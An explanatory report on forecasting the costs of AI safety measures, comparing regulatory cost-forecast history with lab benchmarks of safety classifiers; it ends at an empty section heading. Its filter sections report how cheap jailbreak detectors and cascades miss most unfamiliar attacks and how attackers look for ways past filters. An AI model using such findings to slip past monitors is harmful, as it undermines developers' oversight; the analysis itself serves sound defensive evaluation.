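# How Reliably Can the Costs of AI Safety Measures Be Estimated Before Deployment?

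## What a safety measure costs and how a forecast is checked

AI safety measures are steps developers take to keep an AI system from doing harm or helping its users do harm. For example, a developer may pay people to attack a chatbot before its release, or run a second AI system that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. These measures use computing power and staff time, can delay a product, and sometimes block requests from people with innocent purposes. Companies decide which measures to use, and governments decide which to require, partly based on forecasts of their costs.

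The forecast cost of a safety measure is a company's or regulator's estimate of its cost, stated before the measure is in full use. The realised cost is what the measure actually costs in use. A company may drop a safeguard it could have kept if the forecast is too high, or adopt one it later has to weaken if the forecast is too low. Outsiders often lack the information to check forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and lists the possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and a system's usefulness as a challenge for policymakers.

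### Four measures and their vocabulary

Red-teaming means paid or volunteer attempts to make a system fail, so that its developer can fix the failures. The attackers may be subject experts, crowdworkers or other AI models, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). After release, some companies keep paying for this work through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting a weakness.

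In monitoring, people or software review a system's conversations, written reasoning and actions on a computer for signs of misuse or malfunction. An evaluation suite is a set of tests that a developer runs on a model to measure what it can do and how it behaves.

Filtering blocks dangerous material on its way into or out of a model. The usual tool is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. A safeguard's refusal rate is the share of requests it blocks. Some developers use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard treats as harmful. Some false positives are mistakes, but others are deliberate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a safety margin, which is a band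 of requests that are very probably harmless but that the company sets the classifier to block out of caution.

Screening every request with a large classifier is expensive, so developers often build a cascade, in which a cheap check runs on all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The average cost of screening a request is the cost of the cheap check plus the escalation rate (the share of traffic passed on) times the cost of the expensive check.

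### The kinds of cost, and who bears them

| Cost | What it consists of | Who bears it | Once or continually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Extra processing for classifiers, monitors and tests | Developer, then customers through prices | Continually for filters and monitors; at each round of testing for evaluations |
| Latency | Extra waiting time while checks run | Customers | On each request that waits for a check |
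| False positives | Harmless requests refused or sent to a weaker model | Customers; the developer too if they leave | Continually, at a rate that changes with each retuning |
| Capability loss | A less useful model after safety training or filtering | Customers | For as long as the model is in use |
| Staff time | Building safeguards, attacking them, reviewing flagged cases | Developer | Once for building, continually for review |
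| Delayed release | Weeks or months without the product | Developer, customers and the public | Once per model |
| Privacy and data retention | Stored conversations that a customer would rather not have stored | Customers and the people they write about | Continually |
| Compliance work | Documents, audits and incident reports that a law requires | Developer, and taxpayers who fund the regulator | Once to set up, then at each report or audit |

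Developers usually state a safeguard's computing cost as overhead, meaning the extra computing it needs as a share of what the model uses without it. The full cost includes more than the money spent on chips. When computing is scarce, whatever goes to safety work is unavailable to customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how to pace AI development, therefore counts the services that customers forgo as an opportunity cost.

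Latency and false positives are separate drawbacks of a safety measure, though users experience both as a worse product. *AIR* (2026) is a system that detects and repairs incidents caused by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In tests, its safety checks slowed down harmless tasks even though it misclassified none of them.

Capability loss is often called an alignment tax or safety tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the researcher Jan Leike uses "alignment tax" more broadly, for any added cost of making a system act as intended. He divides it into lost performance, development effort and time to deployment. He also proposes measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the safer model needs to regain its old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it must write four answers on a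 tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, although by his own definition only the three additional answers should count, which makes it 30 percent. This method works only where more computing can restore the lost performance, so it can't measure the loss to a user whose question the model will not answer at all.

A developer can also trade one kind of cost for another. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic explained that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. It therefore accepted more false positives in return for less delay, which moved part of the cost from everyone waiting for the model to people with biology questions. A forecast would have needed to cover both the delay and the false positives to describe that decision.

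Privacy costs are the hardest to express in money. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page sets a default minimum of 30 days for storing prompts and answers on the company's most capable models, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports objections from businesses that the rule made those models difficult to use with sensitive information. Anthropic is now phasing in an arrangement that lets customers keep the stored data on infrastructure they control. A bank or hospital that avoids a model because of the storage rule loses the model's whole value, and the developer's computing bill does not include that loss.

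### Counting cases and pricing them

Most of these costs fit one simple identity:

total cost = fixed cost + (number of cases × cost per case)

The fixed cost is what the developer pays regardless of how much people use the system, such as the salaries of the engineers who build a classifier. Leike observes that most of the development cost of aligning a model does not depend on the model's size, so it is also fixed. A case is one unit of what the measure handles. For a filter, a case is a request; for a human reviewer, a flagged conversation; for a red team, an hour of attack; and for a new law, a company.

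An error in any of the three terms can make a forecast of the total wrong. Two of these errors are the quantity error, which comes from miscounting the cases, firms or requests the measure affects, and the unit-cost error, which comes from overestimating or underestimating the cost of each case.

Suppose a company plans to have people review every conversation that its monitor flags. The monitor costs 200,000 dollars to build, and each review costs 4 dollars. The company expects 10 million conversations a year and expects the monitor to flag 1 percent of them, which makes 100,000 reviews. The forecast is therefore 200,000 + (100,000 × 4) = 600,000 dollars. People actually hold 20 million conversations, and the monitor flags 2 percent of them, which makes 400,000 reviews. The monitor and each review cost what the company forecast, but the total is 1.8 million dollars, three times the forecast.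 Traffic and the flag rate were each double what the company expected, so the cost of reviews quadrupled. The total only tripled because the cost of building the monitor was fixed.

With *F* for the fixed cost, *N* for the number of cases, *c* for the cost per case, *T* for the total, and a hat over each forecast value, the whole error splits into four parts:

$$T - \hat{T} = (F - \hat{F}) + (N - \hat{N})\,\hat{c} + \hat{N}\,(c - \hat{c}) + (N - \hat{N})(c - \hat{c})$$

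The second part is the quantity error, the third is the unit-cost error, and the last is the error remaining when both occur together. In the example, only the quantity error is nonzero. It is 300,000 extra reviews at 4 dollars each, or 1.2 million dollars.

Errors in the parts of a cost forecast can also cancel out. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, give a hypothetical pollution rule that a regulator expects to affect 100 plants at 200,000 dollars each. If the rule actually affects 200 plants at 100,000 dollars each, the total is still 20 million dollars. The forecast total is correct even though both estimates behind it are wrong by a factor of two. Anyone who used the forecast to predict the cost of extending the rule to another industry would probably get that cost wrong.

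How much of an error is a quantity error and how much is a unit-cost error depends on what counts as a case. In the review example, if a case is a conversation instead of a review, the company forecast 10 million cases at 4 cents each and got 20 million at 8 cents. Part of the quantity error now looks like a unit-cost error, although forecast and actual spending have not changed. The same ambiguity affects cascades, where an unexpectedly high escalation rate raises both the number of expensive checks and the average cost per request. A claim that "unit costs were right" is therefore hard to interpret unless the unit is specified.

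### When a forecast can be made

At the design stage, nobody has built the measure, so the forecaster multiplies assumed traffic by assumed prices. Governments usually write their impact assessments at this stage, estimating a proposed rule's costs and benefits.

A laboratory test replaces some of the assumptions with measurements on a fixed set of prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adjusted several of their classifiers to a refusal rate of 0.1 percent on WildChat, a standard dataset of chatbot conversations. Such tests are good for estimating the cost of a single check but less reliable for estimating the number of cases, because the mix of prompts in a test set may not match what customers will type next year.

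Shadow deployment means running a safeguard on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. The model is already on sale, but the safeguard is not yet in force, so the result still counts as a forecast of the safeguard's cost. This method directly counts the requests the safeguard would block. Because the safeguard blocks nothing during the test, the method cannot show whether customers would rephrase their questions, complain or cancel their subscriptions, or whether attackers would adapt.

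In a limited release, a developer gives the safeguard, or the model with its safeguards, to a restricted group. This shows how real users react, but the group is rarely typical of all users. For example, Anthropic gave an earlier model of Fable 5's class only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. Security engineers' requests are a poor guide to how often a biology teacher will trigger a filter.

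### What a fair comparison needs

A forecast can be checked only against the outcome of the same measure. Safeguards can change after the forecast is made, and so can laws. Harrington and colleagues found that the rule in force sometimes differs from the one whose cost the agency had estimated. The measure also has to have the effect that the forecaster assumed. In another of their hypothetical cases, the cost per plant is exactly as predicted, but the plants were already cleaner than assumed, so the rule removes 2,500 units of pollution instead of 7,500 and each unit costs three times as much to remove. Similarly, if a filter costs less than forecast because its developer set it to catch fewer attacks, the lower cost does not show that the forecast was too high.

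The forecast and the figure used to check it must also cover the same costs and activities. Harrington and colleagues list the costs that American regulators typically include in their estimates. Regulators routinely counted equipment and running costs, rarely counted the government's own monitoring and enforcement, and left out the diversion of managers' attention. If a later study reaches a higher total because it includes managers' time, that is not evidence that the agency misjudged the costs it did count.

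A forecast and the outcome it is checked against need the same unit and, where possible, the same measurement conditions. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of safeguards for AI agents in business settings, compares the safeguards' delay and cost per action on the same cases and in the same computing environment. A comparison of forecast with outcome can't be controlled as tightly, because it examines the effect of moving to live use.

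Finally, a cost estimate needs a stated baseline, the situation without the measure. Harrington and colleagues point out that before a rule takes effect, analysts must imagine the world both with and without it. Afterwards they can observe the world with the rule but must still imagine the world without it, so realised costs are also partly hypothetical. A model trained for safety refuses some requests even with no classifier attached, and those refusals are not a cost of the classifier. The choice of baseline also changes the reported figure. One Anthropic classifier system needs 3.5 percent of the computing its predecessor needed, and it adds roughly 1 percent to the computing of the model it guards.

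Two of Anthropic's own figures fail these conditions for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues report that one classifier system refuses 0.05 percent of requests, while the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Because the first figure counts refused requests and the second counts sessions in which safeguards trigger, they don't establish that the newer safeguards interfere up to a hundred times as often.

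One figure counts requests and the other counts sessions, so they cannot be compared directly. A session can contain many requests, and it counts as affected if the safeguard flags any of them. If a filter flagged each request independently with a probability of 0.05 percent, it would affect about 1 percent of 20-request sessions and 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, of 100-request sessions. A request rate of 0.05 percent and a session rate of 4.9 percent could therefore describe the same filter. Real flags are not independent, since a person with one question about viruses tends to have several, and this clustering would lower the session rate. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing the number of requests in each session and how flags cluster, and neither announcement provides this information.

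The two figures also differ in scope and outcome. The 0.05 percent comes from a shadow deployment of a system that guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it counts requests the system would have refused. The 5 percent is a ceiling on fallbacks, in which another model answers the user, and it covers cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Neither figure is strictly a false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any that deserved refusal.

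## Older regulations: how far cost forecasts missed, and why

The largest group of before-and-after cost comparisons covers pollution and workplace safety rules, most of them American. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote most of the rules studied. Since 1981, presidential orders have required federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them, so researchers usually have a written forecast to check. Actual costs are harder to find because agencies rarely go back to measure them. Independent researchers tend to study rules for which data already exist.

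### How often the forecasts were too high

Harrington and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within the agency's stated error range, or within 25 percent of the estimate if the agency gave a single figure. The journal version of their study, published in 2000, reports that agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 of 28 rules and underestimated only 3. The abstract of their 1999 draft gives 12 overestimates and 6 underestimates among 25 rules. The 6 appears to be a mistake, because the draft's rule-by-rule results contain 12 overestimates, 2 underestimates, 5 accurate forecasts and 6 unclear cases.

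The results for unit cost, which usually means the cost of removing one unit of pollution, are less one-sided. In the draft, EPA's unit costs were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. OSHA's were too high for three, too low for two and accurate for three. State and foreign agencies did worse, overestimating unit costs in six of seven cases. EPA and OSHA overestimated total costs mainly because they expected their rules to achieve more than they did. OSHA overestimated the reduction a rule would achieve in five of eight cases and never underestimated it. A rule that costs less than forecast for this reason also protects people less than forecast.

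*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) summarises nine newer case studies with 34 comparisons and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Only 12 of the comparisons concern costs. Ten of those forecasts were too high, two were too low, and none fell within the 25 percent band. The 12 comparisons are far from independent, which weakens the evidence of overestimation. Nine of the ten overestimates come from two programmes: efficiency standards for five household appliances, and a loan fund for water treatment in four states.

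Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, drew on 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. They could compare total costs with EPA's forecasts for only three rules, and the data for those covered only some firms, years or types of cost. EPA had probably overestimated two and got the third about right. The accurate forecast was for the early years of a programme that let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. The plants traded less than EPA expected, which raised costs, but they also found cheaper ways to cut emissions. Fraas and colleagues decline to say whether EPA's forecasts generally run high or low.

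In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), R. David Simpson, an economist who worked at EPA, collects ten earlier surveys of such comparisons and reports that overestimates outnumbered underestimates in every one. Two of those surveys, one by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and one of British rules by MacLeod and colleagues, appear below with the reviews already described.

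| Review | Comparisons | Forecast total too high | Too low | About right or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 version | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| OMB, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Morgenstern | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues | 13 | 2 | 0 | 11 |

OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, so adding up the rows would count some rules twice. OMB's sample is the largest and comes closest to an even split.

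All these forecasts came from government agencies. Companies forecast much higher costs for the rules they have to pay for. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges that examined 12 rules, mostly using industry estimates. Every estimate was too high, and 11 of the 12 were more than double the actual cost.

### Why the forecasts missed

Fraas and colleagues found that the most common cause of forecast error was a wrong baseline, which affected 8 of their 13 rules. If the baseline is wrong, so is the estimate of how much change the rule will require. OSHA assumed the wrong exposure levels for its 1972 asbestos rule and greatly overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect. Forecasters failed to account for about two million tons of sulphur dioxide reductions that would have happened without the sulphur dioxide programme, partly because railway deregulation made it easier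 to ship low-sulphur coal.

Incomplete compliance also lowers total costs. OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens cost more per unit of pollution removed than the agency had forecast, but industry spent far less in total because many plants did not fully comply. Employers met OSHA's lead standard mostly with protective gear instead of the ventilation and other engineering changes it had planned for, and the air in their plants stayed heavily contaminated for years. In both cases, higher-than-forecast unit costs discouraged firms from doing the work, which made the total lower than forecast. Four of the 12 overestimates in the 1999 draft involved compliance that differed substantially from what the agency had assumed.

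Firms that do comply often find a method that the forecaster did not consider. This happened with 10 of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues reviewed. Some paper mills responded to limits on pollution from bleaching by making less bleached paper. Car manufacturers reformulated their paints instead of installing expensive equipment to capture the fumes. Harrington and colleagues describe a proposed limit on a pesticide residue in beef. Officials expected it to require the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took precautions and only three had to be destroyed.

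The most commonly cited explanation is new technology. Forecasters assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulphur dioxide from power-plant smoke, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95 percent. When analysts estimated the cost of phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet commercially manufacture the main substitute for the one in car air conditioners. Within about five years, most new American cars used that substitute. Makers of vinyl chloride plastics adopted a new process within a year of OSHA's rule, and their direct costs were 20 to 25 percent of the forecast.

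Forecasters can also expect too much of technology. EPA's 2010 renewable fuel standard relied on large quantities of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, which producers failed to deliver at commercial scale. Fuel companies had to hold credits to show they had met the standard, and Morgenstern reports that credit prices exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013 and 2014. Speculation probably inflated those prices, and the researchers who studied them treated them as an upper limit on the cost. Even so, average prices were well above the forecast. EPA had also relied on a single prediction of fuel prices, in which petrol would cost almost twice as much as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed close together.

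Harrington and colleagues attribute other errors to the way agencies write rules:

- **Late changes.** Agencies often soften a rule shortly before issuing it, without updating the cost estimate. A study of 12 rules found that agencies had made cost-saving changes to all of them during drafting.
- **Maximum-cost estimates.** An agency may have to show a court that firms can afford to comply. It therefore prices a technology that already exists, though firms will use that technology only if nothing cheaper meets the standard.
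- **One-sided correction.** Companies complain when an agency underestimates their costs, and the agency corrects the figure. Nobody has the same reason to report an overestimate. OSHA overlooked an important substitute for formaldehyde and so forecast too high a cost. Harrington and colleagues think someone would probably have caught the mistake if it had pushed the estimate down.

Their sample was too small to show which cause matters most. They also warn that it contains unusually many rules that use permits or fees, which leave firms free to choose how to cut pollution. Economists like to study such rules, and market prices make the costs easier to observe. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight such rules in the sample, so it may exaggerate how often forecasts are too high.

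### Whether the overestimates prove bias

A forecasting method is biased if its errors do not average to zero. Simpson argues that the usual evidence does not establish bias, even though most forecasts were too high.

Some researchers divide each forecast by the realised cost and average the results. Suppose that a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal probability. The best forecast is 100, which is right on average. If the cost turns out to be 50, the ratio of forecast to realised cost is 2, and if it turns out to be 150, the ratio is 0.67. The average ratio is therefore

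$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{100}{50}+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{100}{150}=1.33$$

Averaging the ratio of forecast to realised cost makes an unbiased forecast appear a third too high. A cost below the forecast raises the ratio by more than an equally large overrun lowers it. If a rule turns out to cost almost nothing, its ratio can dominate the average.

Counting overestimates can also mislead, because most forecasts can be too high even when they are right on average. If five rules are each forecast to cost 100, and four end up costing 60 and the fifth 260, the average cost is 100. The forecasts are unbiased, but four of the five are too high. This happens when costs are skewed, with many moderate outcomes and a few very expensive ones.

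Simpson gives a reason to expect skew in total costs, which become very large only when the number of cases and the cost per case are both high. He illustrates this with two independent quantities, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their product averages 0.25 but is lower than that about 60 percent of the time.

This amount of skew would not fully explain the record. If an agency always forecast 0.25 in Simpson's illustration, about three in five of its misses of more than 25 percent would be overestimates, whereas Harrington and colleagues found 14 in 17. The example with costs of 60 and 260 comes closer, at four in five, but it assumes that an occasional rule costs several times its forecast.

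Simpson also tested for bias by fitting a line of realised against forecast total cost for the 18 rules with usable figures for both. Unbiased forecasts should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. He found a slope of 0.948 (standard error 0.084) and an intercept close to 0. This is consistent with no bias, but also with realised costs rising by only about 77 cents for each extra dollar of forecast. In the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson cautions that failing to detect bias in so little data is weak evidence that there is none. The sample is also unusual, with eight Dutch rules and only one from EPA.

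Individual forecasts missed by a lot, but it is less clear whether they were too high or too low on average. Across the 18 rules, the forecast ranged from about a fifth of the realised cost to 11 times that cost. Simpson concludes that the problem may be inaccuracy more than bias.

### A large underestimate: the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rule

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, is a well-known example of American financial regulation that cost more than expected. Section 404 requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its financial reports accurate, and requires an independent auditor to attest to that assessment. The rule in the Federal Register (2003) requires the company's annual report to cover both.

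The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wrote that rule. The SEC (2003) estimated that preparing the disclosure would cost 1.24 billion dollars, or about 91,000 dollars per company, and warned that many companies would pay more in the first year. GAO, Congress's audit office, described the 1.24 billion dollars as the rule's annual cost.

The SEC's economists later surveyed companies about their costs (SEC, 2009). Companies that needed an auditor's attestation reported an average cost of $2.87 million before the SEC and the audit regulator eased the requirements in 2007, and $2.33 million afterwards. The earlier average is more than 30 times the forecast, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The survey total includes audit fees and staff time, while the forecast was for preparing a disclosure and may have left out the auditor's work.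 Most of the companies with an attestation were also relatively large, whereas the forecast was an average over about 13,600 companies of all sizes.

Companies that had to provide only the managers' report are a closer match, though they were generally smaller than average. Their median cost before the 2007 changes was 111,000 dollars, not far above the forecast, but their mean cost was 425,000 dollars, nearly five times the forecast. A few companies with very high costs pulled up the mean, the kind of skew Simpson describes. The forecast was close to a typical company's cost, but multiplying it by the number of companies would have badly underestimated the group's total.

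Miscounting companies probably explains little of the gap, because public companies have to file reports with the SEC and are therefore easy to count. The main error was in the cost per company, or in which costs the forecast included. Costs also fell as companies gained experience, so a survey of the first year alone would have overstated the long-run cost.

### The planning fallacy

Large construction projects are known for costing more than planned. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for people's tendency to make optimistic forecasts of their own projects even when they know that similar projects usually ran late or over budget. People make this mistake when they take an inside view, thinking through the steps of their own plan and overlooking the many ways it could go wrong. Taking an outside view means starting from the results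 of similar projects.

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg helped turn the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past projects, measures how far their costs departed from their budgets, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. If half of comparable tunnels cost at least 30 percent more than planned, a city that wants an even chance of staying within budget should add 30 percent to its engineers' estimate.

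Using data about past projects corrects honest optimism, but some low estimates are deliberate. Harrington and colleagues recount how Robert Moses, who built much of New York's infrastructure, underestimated the costs of his projects on purpose to win approval, then asked for more money once construction was under way. They also cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, where local officials greatly overestimated ridership and underestimated costs. The study attributed this to federal subsidies that favoured expensive projects. Better data about past projects would not have removed that incentive.

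Choosing between options can also produce underestimates, even if each estimate is unbiased. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose three safeguards would each add 5 percent to a model's computing costs, but tests give estimates of 3, 5 and 7 percent. The estimates are right on average, but a developer that picks the safeguard with the lowest one will expect costs to rise by 3 percent when they will actually rise by 5 percent.

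Regulators more often overestimate costs, while builders underestimate them. Harrington and colleagues attribute this difference to the people who check the figures. An agency and its contractors both want their project to go ahead, so neither draws attention to a low estimate. Regulated companies want to avoid the expense, so they object loudly when the regulator's estimate is too low.

Reference-class forecasting also needs a suitable set of past cases. If a new rule were forecast to cost 100 million dollars, the range of errors in Simpson's 18 rules would imply a realised cost between about 9 million and 480 million, which is too wide a range to settle most decisions. Narrowing it would require a set of similar measures, but AI developers have published few cases in which forecast and realised costs are comparable.

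### Which causes should carry over to AI

Errors about the baseline, meaning what would happen without the measure, should affect forecasts of AI safety costs in the same way. A company that forecasts the cost of a filter has to predict how many requests people will send and how many the model would refuse without the filter. A government that forecasts the cost of an AI law has to know which safety work companies already do. If they already test their models for dangerous abilities, an estimate that counts every test the law requires will overstate the cost the law adds.

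Behaviour should matter too. Customers may rephrase a blocked question or move to another product, much as paper mills changed what they made. A company may also relax a safeguard that proves expensive. It would then spend less than forecast, for the same reason that spending on coke ovens fell short, and users would get less protection than planned.

Engineers can make AI safeguards cheaper, as they did with scrubbers. Anthropic's newer classifier system, for example, needs far less computing than its predecessor. A forecast based on the first working version of a safeguard may therefore be too high. But the renewable fuel standard shows the risk of assuming such savings before anyone has achieved them.

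The procedural causes of error depend on who makes the forecast. Government estimates for AI laws face the same industry lobbying as estimates for older rules, and may face the same legal challenges. Inside a company, a safety team that wants approval for its own project may estimate too low, like a city that wants a railway. A product team that opposes the safeguard has an incentive to estimate too high.

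Older rules offer little guidance on the cost of stopping attackers, because pollutants such as sulphur dioxide do not adapt to the controls placed on them. People who want to misuse an AI model search for ways past its filters and share what they find. The developer may then have to add checks or block more requests, so the cost of a safeguard can rise after release even as each check becomes cheaper. The nearest parallel in these studies is the phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide that Californian strawberry growers used to treat soil. Fraas and colleagues report that new plant diseases appeared after growers switched to alternatives, and may have slowed the change. Because attackers work around safeguards deliberately, which plant diseases do not, past savings from learning and innovation are a weaker guide to the cost of stopping deliberate misuse than to the cost of preventing accidents.

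## Laboratory tests of filters and safety training

A laboratory test of a safeguard keeps everything except the safeguard fixed. Researchers run the same prompts on the same machine and record how long each check takes and which prompts the safeguard misclassifies. If the safeguard changes the model itself, as safety training does, they compare the model's scores before and after the change on standard exams in mathematics, science or programming.

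### From milliseconds to dollars

Two numbers give a first estimate of what a filter costs to run: the hourly price of the machine, *P*, and the latency of one check in milliseconds, *L*. An hour has 3,600,000 milliseconds. A machine that is never idle and handles one request at a time therefore completes 3,600,000 ÷ *L* requests an hour, and a million requests cost

$$\frac{P \times L}{3{,}600{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = \frac{P \times L}{3.6}\ \text{dollars.}$$

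At 1.006 dollars an hour and 50 milliseconds per check, that is about 14 dollars per million requests.

Real machines sit idle for part of the day because a company has to rent enough of them for its busiest hour. If they run only a quarter of the time, a million requests cost four times as much, or about 56 dollars. Batching, which means processing several requests together, lowers the cost. If a machine can check eight requests at once in 100 milliseconds, it spends 12.5 milliseconds per request. A million requests then cost about 3.50 dollars on a fully used machine, but each user waits 100 milliseconds instead of 50.

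Published latencies for the same filter can differ widely for such reasons. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 418 milliseconds per request, handled one at a time, for WildGuard, a filter with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 74 milliseconds per request in batches of eight. The two teams also used different prompts and possibly different hardware, so the share of the gap due to batching is unknown.

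### What filters cost on the bench

Majhi and colleagues compared filters that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. The cheapest filters run on ordinary processors (CPUs) and classify prompts mainly by the words and short strings of letters they contain. The others are small language models that need graphics chips (GPUs), the processors that run most AI systems.

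| Filter | Runs on | Latency (ms) | Dollars per million requests | Familiar attacks caught | Unfamiliar attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (word patterns) | CPU | 3.4 | 0.17 | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| LightGBM (word patterns) | CPU | 49.4 | 2.77 | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 24.3 | 6.80 | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | GPU | 27.5 | 7.68 | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2B | GPU | 48.5 | 13.54 | 97.1% | 66.5% |

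The paper's printed formula divides by 3,600 instead of 3.6, so it gives Gemma's price per thousand requests, 1.4 cents, rather than per million. The table's prices are correct for a million requests, except that the SVM filter should cost 19 cents, not 17, at the stated $0.202 an hour. That makes Gemma about 72 times as expensive as the SVM filter, not 80 times as the paper reports.

The choice of hardware is a larger source of uncertainty. Majhi and colleagues timed the CPU filters on a 32-core server and the GPU filters on A100s, which are powerful data-centre chips. They then applied Amazon's rental prices for smaller machines, including a CPU machine with only four virtual processors, but did not run the filters on them. If the filters run more slowly on those machines, the true costs are higher than the table shows.

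### Why a cheap filter can turn out expensive

The last two columns of the table come from different ways of dividing the same data. The researchers gathered 43,523 prompts from nine public collections, 55 percent of them attacks. For the familiar test, they mixed all nine collections and set aside some prompts at random for testing. For the unfamiliar test, they trained the filters on four collections and tested them on the other five. The lightweight filters caught about 96 percent of attacks in the familiar test but only about a quarter in the unfamiliar one, because they had learned the vocabulary of the collections they were trained on and the new attacks used other words.

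Mamba's 97.5 percent may not justify paying more. The unfamiliar test contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, and Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of those 100. Majhi and colleagues also used a single trained version of Mamba for all their tests. If its training data came from the mixed collections, it had already seen prompts from the five supposedly unfamiliar ones, which would have given it an advantage. Gemma's results suggest that this advantage could be large. After training on the mixed collections, its F1 on the unfamiliar test, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching attacks and penalises false positives, rose from 0.795 to 0.997.

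Unfamiliar traffic also changes the cost of a cascade. Majhi and colleagues built one in which LightGBM passed the prompts it was uncertain about to Mamba. It escalated 1.9 percent of prompts in the familiar test and 20.3 percent in the unfamiliar one. If LightGBM checks every prompt, the cost per million rises from 2.90 dollars (2.77 + 0.019 × 6.80) to 4.15 dollars (2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80). The paper gives 3.58 dollars for the unfamiliar case, apparently because it leaves out the LightGBM check on prompts that go on to Mamba. The cascade still missed 1,910 of the 3,196 attacks, because LightGBM often classified attacks as harmless with high confidence and so did not escalate them. To catch those attacks, a developer would have to send far more traffic to the more expensive filter than the familiar test suggested.

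False positives can cost much more than running the filter. In the familiar test, LightGBM blocked 68 of 2,756 harmless prompts, or 2.5 percent. At that rate, screening a million harmless requests would use $2.77 of computing and block about 25,000 of them. If the company lost one cent of business per blocked request, it would lose about $250. Harmless prompts in jailbreak collections probably look more like attacks than everyday questions do, so the rate on live traffic could be much lower. Laboratory tests can't measure that rate or how blocked users would react.

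Developers can monitor traffic for changes after release, but this has its own costs. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied a monitor that raises an alarm when the pattern of a filter's scores changes. On traffic as varied as a live product's, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times the original rate unless he recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. If staff investigate every alarm, a budget based on the original rate would be far too small, which is a quantity error.

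### How quickly unit costs change

Even an accurate laboratory cost estimate can soon be out of date. GuardReasoner, a filter from 2025, writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Liu and colleagues found that its eight-billion-parameter version took 792 milliseconds per request. Their own filter of the same size, REALGUARD, reasons in internal numerical states instead of words and took 57 milliseconds. It was also slightly more accurate, with an average F1 of 84.9 percent against 84.0. At the same hourly price and level of use, the cost per request falls by a factor of about 14.

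Training the new filter takes little compute. One training run for the larger REALGUARD took 120 GPU-hours, not counting data preparation and trial runs. The filter saves about 0.735 seconds per request, so on the same kind of chip, the time saved would equal the time spent on that run after roughly 590,000 requests.

The error in a forecast would have depended on which existing filter the forecaster used as a reference. WildGuard, a 2024 filter that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, took 74 milliseconds in the same comparison, with an average F1 of 81.7 percent. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, from 2025, took 54 milliseconds and reached 84.5 percent on its more lenient setting. A forecast based on either would have been close to REALGUARD's latency, while one based on GuardReasoner would have been 14 times too high.

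The delay also depends on what the filter must produce. REALGUARD can explain its verdicts in writing, which takes another 245 milliseconds. If a company or regulator wanted an explanation for every request, the total delay would be about 302 milliseconds per request, more than five times the delay for the verdict alone.

### What safety training costs a reasoning model

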